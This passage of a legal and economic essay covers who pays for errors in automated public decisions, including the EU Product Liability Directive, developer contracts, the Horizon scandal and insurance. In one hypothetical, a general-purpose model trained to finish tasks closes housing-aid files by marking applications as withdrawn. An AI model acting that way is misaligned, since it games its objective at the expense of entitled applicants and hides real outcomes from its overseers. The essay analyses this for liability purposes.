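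Courts have often relied, without much evidence, on the fear that liability makes public authorities over-cautious. According to Norton's *Is “Defensive Practice” Defensible?* (2018), this fear is a major reason why New Zealand judges refuse to hold that a public authority owed a duty of care. The opposing view is that liability encourages responsible administration. *State Liability* notes that the comparative lawyer Markesinis and his co-authors dismissed the supposed chilling effect as "just speculation".

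Studies disagree about whether liability makes public authorities over-cautious. De Mot and Faure attribute this partly to the lack of a theory of when to expect the effect. In *State Liability* they point out that a private firm pays for its own excessive precautions, but when a safety inspector demands too much, the inspected company pays. Over-caution should therefore be most common where outsiders bear its cost.

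This distinction is useful for automated decisions. If the agency in the running example wasted €250,000 a year on unnecessary software tests, it would pay an extra €2.50 for each of its 100,000 decisions. If it instead asked every applicant for another document that took an hour to find, the public would lose 100,000 hours. Only the first kind of waste would appear in the agency's accounts. An agency can test a program once for everyone, whereas a doctor has to repeat a test for every patient, so excessive testing costs the agency fairly little.

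### Why agencies gave up 61 automated systems

Case histories of abandoned systems are the only evidence here that directly concerns automated decisions. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused, cancelled or banned. They studied 12 in more detail and interviewed 23 people. Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the decisions to stop a system, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, critical media coverage to 24 and legal action to 19.

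The data don't show that lawsuits caused about a third of the cancellations. Redden and colleagues recorded 147 reasons for 61 decisions, an average of more than two each, and did not try to identify the decisive one. They also grouped claims for compensation with cases in which people only asked a court to stop the system. Agencies don't always give the real reason, and officials worried about a lawsuit may prefer to announce that a tool didn't work well enough.

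A bigger problem is that the sample contains no systems that survived. Legal action played a part in 31% of the cancellations, but if 31% of the systems still in use had also faced legal action, it would not help predict which systems agencies abandon. Redden and colleagues found their cases by asking experts and searching news reports and public documents, so they probably missed many tools that agencies dropped quietly. That method also tends to exaggerate the role of the press. The researchers classed 18 of the 61 cases as pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. These cases show little about how an agency reacts to harm it has already caused.

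Dates can sometimes rule out a lawsuit as the cause of a change in government behaviour. Michigan's agency stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, and Grant Bauserman sued in September, so his claim did not cause the change, although fear of similar claims might have. The dates don't show whether the class action over Robodebt helped end the scheme, because it began in the month the scheme ended, after years of critical tribunal decisions, press coverage and official inquiries.

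These pressures also reinforce one another, so it may make little sense to ask how much each contributed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) identifies independent audits as extremely effective, and finds that what a system's owner disclosed, and when, strongly affected how long a harmful system lasted. People can't sue over a system they have never heard of, and a lawsuit can produce documents for journalists, whose articles bring in more claimants. Abolishing compensation might therefore weaken the other pressures, even if no agency ever changed a program because of a damages award alone.

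A good case history can show how a decision came about. If minutes record that managers discussed the cost of claims and then ordered new tests, liability probably mattered in that case. But cancelling an automated tool doesn't prove that people are better off, because the agency may replace it with another that makes the same mistakes, or with overworked staff. Finding out would require comparing error rates before and after the change.

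A government could produce better evidence quite cheaply by making agencies start paying compensation for their own errors at different times, in random order. Meanwhile, auditors would recheck a random sample of decisions at every agency. If errors fell first at the agencies that had started paying, the charge would be the likely reason. The auditors should also record how long applicants waited and how many gave up, since an agency might reduce its errors by deciding fewer cases.

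## Making the developer pay: recourse, contracts and product liability

An agency that compensates a citizen may be paying for a developer's mistake. Private companies write much of the software that agencies use, and some flaws are visible only to the company that trained the model. In *Intelligence artificielle et action publique*, the Conseil d'État would let the citizen claim from the agency alone, and the agency could then recover the money from the developer.

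The reasoning is mainly practical. A public body can always pay, so the victim gains little by suing anyone else, and experts can dispute the cause of the harm after she has been compensated. She may still sue a private developer directly, for instance under product liability rules, but she would then have to prove the defect herself.

The agency can sue the developer under their contract or take over the victims' own claims against the developer (subrogation), and the two routes may produce very different sums. Suppose the agency in the running example has paid €3 million to 2,000 people, that mislabelled training data caused half of the errors, and that the contract caps the developer's liability at €500,000. Under the contract, the agency recovers at most €500,000 of the €1.5 million that the mislabelling cost it. If it takes over the victims' claims, it gets only what they could have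 won. European product liability law gives them nothing for a stopped benefit, for reasons explained below, but the ordinary French rules on fault do cover financial loss. However, since 2024 the ordinary French courts have let a supplier rely on the limits in its contract even against an outsider whose claim rests on a breach of that contract, so subrogation may not get the agency past the cap.

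### What the contract decides

Under a contract, an agency can recover from the developer only if the developer broke a promise, so the claim depends first on the specification. If an agency orders a program that averages annual income and the program does this correctly, the developer has done what it agreed to do, even if the resulting debts are unlawful. In its tender for MiDAS, for example, Michigan asked for software that could make decisions without staff.

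Accuracy warranties can be less useful than they look. Suppose the developer promises that the tool will get no more than 2% of decisions wrong. If the tool wrongly stops 2,000 benefits in 100,000 decisions, the developer has kept its promise and the agency bears the whole €3 million. With a 1% limit, the developer would have exceeded the limit by 1,000 people, who account for €1.5 million of that sum. The contract also has to specify whose cases count, because a model may easily meet the limit on the developer's test data and exceed it on the agency's claimants.

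An indemnity is the supplier's promise to reimburse the agency for what it pays to other people. It spares the agency some argument about whether compensation counts as its own loss, but adds little if the contract's liability cap also applies to the indemnity. French law disregards a cap when the supplier acted fraudulently or with gross negligence, which the agency would have to prove.

There are decent reasons to cap liability. A start-up with €300,000 in the bank cannot pay €1.5 million whatever it has signed, and a cautious one may not bid. According to the Conseil d'État's study, public buyers already keep young AI companies out by demanding proof of financial strength. An agency that insists on unlimited liability may have only two or three large suppliers to choose from, and they will charge for the risk.

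To recover anything, the agency has to find out why the tool failed. *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* recommends that contracts provide for conciliation and for a joint expert to determine the cause, which should cost less than a dispute between opposing experts. The expert will need the training records and the version of the model that was in use, so the contract should also oblige the developer to keep them and hand them over. A right to audit is of little use to an agency that has nobody able to carry one out, and the study finds that most French local authorities lack the staff to question a supplier's choice of algorithm or training data. It puts the minimum team for building even modest systems at two or three AI engineers, a developer and a data engineer. A town of 3,000 people will never employ such a team, so it needs to share one with other towns.

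Retraining causes the most awkward disputes. A learned model gets worse as rents, wages and claimants change, so somebody has to retrain it. If the agency retrains it, the developer can argue that the flaw appeared afterwards. If the agency skips retraining that the developer prescribed, the agency has been careless. The Conseil d'État suggests that the supplier could bear the cost of retraining if it has made money from the same model under other contracts. The suggestion was about public spending, but it would also leave one party responsible for how the model behaves. Testard points out that French data protection law similarly leaves organisations that jointly control personal data to divide their responsibilities by agreement.

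Governments have begun to publish standard terms for buying AI. The EU's model contractual clauses for public buyers, updated in 2025 to fit the AI Act, cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logs, human oversight and audits. But they leave liability to the main contract. An agency that uses them will find it easier to prove that the developer broke the contract, but will still have to negotiate how much the developer owes for a breach.

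### Which software the new Product Liability Directive covers

Since 1985, European law has made manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products without proof of fault, but it was unclear whether software counted as a product. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, settles this by listing software among the products it covers. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that this includes AI systems, whether the customer installs them or uses them over the internet, and that the law should treat an AI developer as a manufacturer.

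The directive applies only to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The 1985 rules continue to govern older products, so most of the systems that agencies use today fall outside the new law. They may come within it later, because under the recitals a product counts as new once an update or its own continuous learning substantially changes it. The directive would therefore probably cover a scoring tool that an agency bought in 2024 and the developer rebuilds in 2027.

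An agency can also become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. But the directive defines putting into service as first use in the course of a commercial activity, and a ministry that builds or alters a tool for its own police officers is probably not acting commercially. Taxpayer funding alone does not exempt a private supplier, because the recitals treat supplying a publicly funded service as commercial. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

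### Whether a stopped benefit counts as damage

Under the directive, people can claim compensation only for death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damaged or destroyed property, and for destroyed or corrupted data. According to its recitals, pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination should not by themselves lead to liability. A stopped benefit is a pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from injury or damage.

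| What happens | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program wrongly stops a benefit, and the claimant loses €1,500 | No | The loss is purely economic |
| A fraud tool mostly selects people with foreign names | No | Discrimination is not enough by itself |
| A program corrupts a claimant's file at the agency | No | The agency uses the data professionally |
| A false accusation of fraud causes a depression that a doctor certifies | Possibly | Psychological injury counts, but she must show that the software was unsafe |
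| A tool rates a violent man as low risk, and he kills his wife | Possibly | Death counts, but the developer may argue that a rating is only information |
| A surgical robot malfunctions and injures a patient | Yes | Personal injury counts |

A woman who falls ill after a false accusation could claim for her treatment and for earnings she lost through illness, but not for the benefit she lost, because the illness did not cause that loss. Relatives of a victim can claim only if national law allows it.

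The murder case resembles the VioGén killing, except that it assumes a private developer sold the tool after the directive took effect. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the directive treats its failure to do so as relevant to whether it is defective, and the recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. The husband's crime would not reduce the developer's liability, since a third party's contribution does not count against the victim. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product, and a developer could argue that a risk score or a chatbot's answer is information. The better view is probably that software which calculates a wrong score has failed as software, though no court has applied the directive yet.

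So the law that makes it easiest to hold a developer liable does not cover the most common harm from automated public decisions. It still allows national law to cover that harm through claims on other grounds, such as fault or breach of contract.

### Defects, disclosure and defences

Where the EU directive does apply, it favours the claimant. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a benefits calculator is not defective just because it works poorly. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Under the recitals, a manufacturer also cannot make an unsafe product safe by listing everything that might go wrong, so developers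 should not be able to treat a published error rate as a disclaimer.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But once she makes her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in a form that people can understand. The court presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations: the defendant withholds the evidence, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or it obviously malfunctioned. A system without legally required logs would fall under the second. If proof remains excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, without having to explain how the model works. The defendant may rebut all of these presumptions.

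A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after it sold the product. This defence fails if the defect came from software, updates or missing safety updates that remained within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts a model and updates it every month therefore cannot use this defence, but one that gave the model to an agency for retraining possibly can. Manufacturers can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence might well apply to a strange tendency in a new kind of model, at least until researchers publish a test for it.

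The European Union's directive forbids contracts from limiting what a manufacturer owes the injured person. It also lets anyone who has taken over that person's rights bring the claim. An agency that has compensated a patient could argue that it is bringing her claim, so any cap in its contract with the developer does not apply. The developer would reply that the agency agreed to the cap, and the directive does not clearly resolve this.

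### Late national laws

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and several will miss the deadline. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve other states had drafts. France had set up a working group but published no draft, and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament scheduled its final vote for 8 October, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). It adopted the law that week, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that the German rules apply from 9 December. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria's government had still not put a bill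 before parliament five days before the deadline. Northern Ireland, although outside the EU, has to implement the directive by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

A directive binds governments and cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, an injured person has to rely on the existing law, which the courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, she may be able to sue the state for missing the deadline, in which case taxpayers would pay for the developer's defect.

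The national laws will also differ somewhat. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the defence based on scientific knowledge, and that Finland and Sweden propose wording that may make the presumptions easier to obtain. It is unclear whether the directive permits that wording.

### Following government orders in the United States

American developers have tried to use the government's protection from lawsuits. The Supreme Court weakened that strategy on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado for the federal government. Alejandro Menocal, a detainee there in 2014, sued over two policies. One made detainees clean the common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and the other paid them $1 a day for other work. GEO argued that the government had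 authorised both.

GEO relied on *Yearsley* (1940), in which a contractor had built dikes in the Missouri River on government orders and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The Supreme Court held that the contractor owed the family nothing, because the government had validly authorised the work and the contractor had followed its instructions. GEO argued that this gave it immunity from trial, so it could appeal as soon as the trial court ruled against it. The justices disagreed, because a contractor who relies on *Yearsley* is arguing that it acted lawfully, whereas an immunity protects even someone who did not. GEO must therefore wait until after the trial to appeal. Justice Alito, who agreed with the result for other reasons, did not think contractors would become too timid without early appeals.

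If a federal agency orders a software developer to use an unlawful method of averaging income, the agency's authorisation is invalid and *Yearsley* does not protect the developer. If the developer chose the method itself, it cannot claim to have followed orders. The trial court found much the same about GEO's work policies. The defence should still protect a developer whose tool met a lawful specification and produced the expected number of false positives.

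The Supreme Court took a similar approach to military contractors in *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026). A soldier wounded by a suicide bomber at an American base in Afghanistan sued the bomber's employer, Fluor, for negligence (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor*). The Court held that federal law does not block such claims if the government neither required nor authorised what the contractor did (Morrison Foerster, *No Orders, No Preemption*, 2026).

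An older defence, from *Boyle* (1988), protects suppliers of military equipment from claims about its design. It applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that only the supplier knew about. The duty to warn would make sense for software too, because a developer could then rely on the agency's approval only if the developer had disclosed the dangers it knew about.

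These rulings give a benefit claimant no new grounds to sue. She must still show a recognised legal wrong, and American courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

### What Fujitsu paid for Horizon

The British Post Office scandal shows how little a supplier may pay even when a court has found serious faults in its software. Fujitsu supplied the Post Office, a state-owned company, with Horizon, an accounting system that recorded transactions in local branches and sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the decisions itself, using Horizon's records as evidence to demand money from the people who ran the branches and to prosecute many of them. More than 900 were convicted between 1999 and 2015, some in prosecutions brought by other authorities.

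In the main civil case, 555 claimants sued only the Post Office. In December 2019 the Post Office agreed to pay £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the litigation, and a judge then found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. The government later set up further compensation schemes, which had paid more than £1 billion by June 2025. Fujitsu's European head told a parliamentary committee in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute, but it had not done so by mid-2025.

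The victims eventually got their money from a solvent public body, as the Conseil d'État recommends. But recovering it from the supplier is hard after so long. An English claim for breach of contract normally expires six years after the breach, and by 2019 some of the bugs were far older than that. The Post Office would also have had to answer for its own conduct, since it chose to prosecute and had insisted for years that Horizon was reliable. Throughout the dispute it depended on Fujitsu to keep its branches running, which put it in a poor position to sue. An agency that wants to preserve its claim should notify the developer of the first credible fault and get the developer to agree to suspend the time limit.

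### When two parties can prevent the error

The earlier model of care had one injurer. Here there are two. Let a be what the agency spends on care, d what the developer spends, p(a, d) the chance of harm, and h the size of the harm. Society wants the combination that minimises

a + d + p(a, d)h

The developer controls the training data, the model and the tests before delivery, while the agency controls the system's purpose, the score threshold at which it acts, the records it feeds in and the officials' review. Making one of them pay for everything gives the other no reason to be careful. The developer saves money by testing less if the agency never recovers anything from it, and the agency can set a reckless threshold if the developer reimburses every euro.

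If both the agency and the developer knew about a flaw, the contract would matter less, because the agency could pay the developer to fix it. Flaws that only the developer can see are harder to deal with. Suppose the developer discovers that people who had not answered a letter were labelled as fraudsters in its training data. Relabelling the data and retraining the model would cost €800,000 and prevent 1,000 of the 2,000 wrongful stops. Those 1,000 stops cause €1.5 million of harm, so the repair is worth making. The next table shows what the flaw costs the developer if every victim claims and the agency can prove the cause.

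| Contract | Cost of the flaw to the developer | Does it pay to repair the flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| No recourse | €0 | No |
| Liability capped at €500,000 | €500,000 | No |
| Liability capped at €1 million | €1 million | Yes |
| No cap | €1.5 million | Yes |

Under the €500,000 cap, the developer saves €300,000 by keeping quiet about the flaw, while the agency loses €1 million that it can't recover. If other failures have already used up the cap, the flaw costs the developer nothing.

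Removing the cap is not always enough, because the developer only reimburses what the agency has paid. If half the victims claim, the developer owes €750,000, which is less than the repair would cost. The repair saves it money only if more than 53% of victims claim. At HMRC's rate of one in 275, the agency would have about €5,500 to recover, too little to cover the legal costs of recovering it. Recourse against developers therefore does little to prevent errors unless citizens get compensation first.

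In this example both sides would gain if the developer disclosed the flaw, because the developer would repair it for €300,000 or more and the agency would pay up to €1 million. But disclosure also reveals that the developer may have broken the contract, and its other customers may hear about it. A contract could encourage disclosure by keeping the liability cap for flaws the developer reports promptly and removing it for flaws the developer hides. It should also remove the cap for flaws that the agreed tests would have found, to avoid rewarding developers who don't look.

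Economists have a solution for cases with two parties. The first pays for the harm unless the second was careless, in which case the second pays. The second party then takes enough care to avoid paying, and the first has a reason to reduce the remaining loss because it bears that loss. The Conseil d'État's arrangement works roughly like this, with the agency bearing any loss it does not recover from a careless developer. A court has to judge the developer's care, which is hard when the mistake lies in millions of training examples. The economists Guerra, Parisi and Pi have proposed the reverse for robots, with operators and victims paying for their own carelessness and the manufacturer paying for accidents that were nobody's fault.

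For a learned model, there is a good case for leaving the remaining loss with the developer, because a court can check an agency's threshold and review records more easily than it can check how the developer trained the model. The agency, which decides how much to automate, would still have a reason not to automate too much, because a developer that expected to pay for errors would raise its price. This works only if the price depends on use, since a flat licence fee would charge an agency that scores 1,000 people as much as one that scores a million.

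### One model in many agencies

Agencies increasingly build their tools on general-purpose models, which a developer trains for many uses and sells to many customers. Suppose 20 towns use the same model to process applications for housing aid, and each has instructed it to clear the backlog. The developer rewarded the model for finishing tasks during training, and it has learned to mark an application as withdrawn when a document is missing, since this closes the file. Both sides contributed to this misaligned behaviour, because the developer's training created the tendency and the towns' instruction to clear the backlog triggered it.

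If 50 people in each of 20 towns lose €1,500, each town faces €75,000 of harm and the total is €1.5 million. Investigating the model costs €100,000, so no town has a financial reason to do it alone, even if every victim claims, and the developer may never hear about the problem. A shared investigation would cost each town €5,000. The towns would also see that the same odd withdrawals had occurred in all 20 places, which is better evidence of a flaw in the model than any one town could collect.

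A developer with many customers has more reason to take care, because one repair protects all of them. In the previous example, a cap of €500,000 made an €800,000 repair unprofitable. If two agencies suffered the same harm and could each recover €500,000, the repair would cost less than the €1 million in claims. The *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* study recommends national investment in shared systems, mainly so that public buyers can negotiate lower margins. A national buyer could also collect error reports and combine the claims.

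An intermediary company often adapts the developer's general model for the towns, and each contract in the chain may have its own cap on damages. If the intermediary owes the towns €500,000 but paid only €20,000 for access to the model, under terms that limit damages to the fees paid, it can recover only €20,000 from the developer. The developer then has almost nothing at stake, although it is the only party able to retrain the model. The directive lets an injured person sue the manufacturer of a defective component directly, and no contract can remove that right. But the families who lost housing aid cannot use it, because they suffered only financial loss. The directive also lets a manufacturer agree to waive recourse against a small company whose software it uses, which protects young firms but weakens incentives.

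### Insurance for developers

Insurance can give a developer the means to keep its promise to pay. Like an official whose savings are smaller than the harm, a start-up with €300,000 in assets has too little to lose to take enough care. An agency could require the start-up to carry €2 million of cover and cap its liability at the same amount. As with insurance for towns, the premium has to depend on how well the developer tests its software. Otherwise, the cover will protect the agency's budget but weaken the developer's reason to be careful.

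General-purpose models are harder to insure because one flaw can affect every customer at once. Suppose 20 agencies each use a different tool, and each tool has a 5% chance a year of causing €3 million in claims. The insurer expects to pay €3 million a year and would pay more than €9 million in only about one year in 60. If all 20 agencies use the same model, the expected cost doesn't change, but the insurer pays nothing in 19 years out of 20 and €60 million in the other. It has to hold far more capital, so it will charge more, exclude such losses, or limit its cover to a sum that an agency would exhaust quickly.

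A public body may be better able than an insurer to absorb a loss of that size, so it could make sense for developers to insure the first few million and for the state to bear the rest. The state should then charge developers for that protection and reserve the right to inspect their models, as an insurer would. The Product Liability Directive requires the European Commission to evaluate it by the end of 2030 and to report on whether insurance is available.
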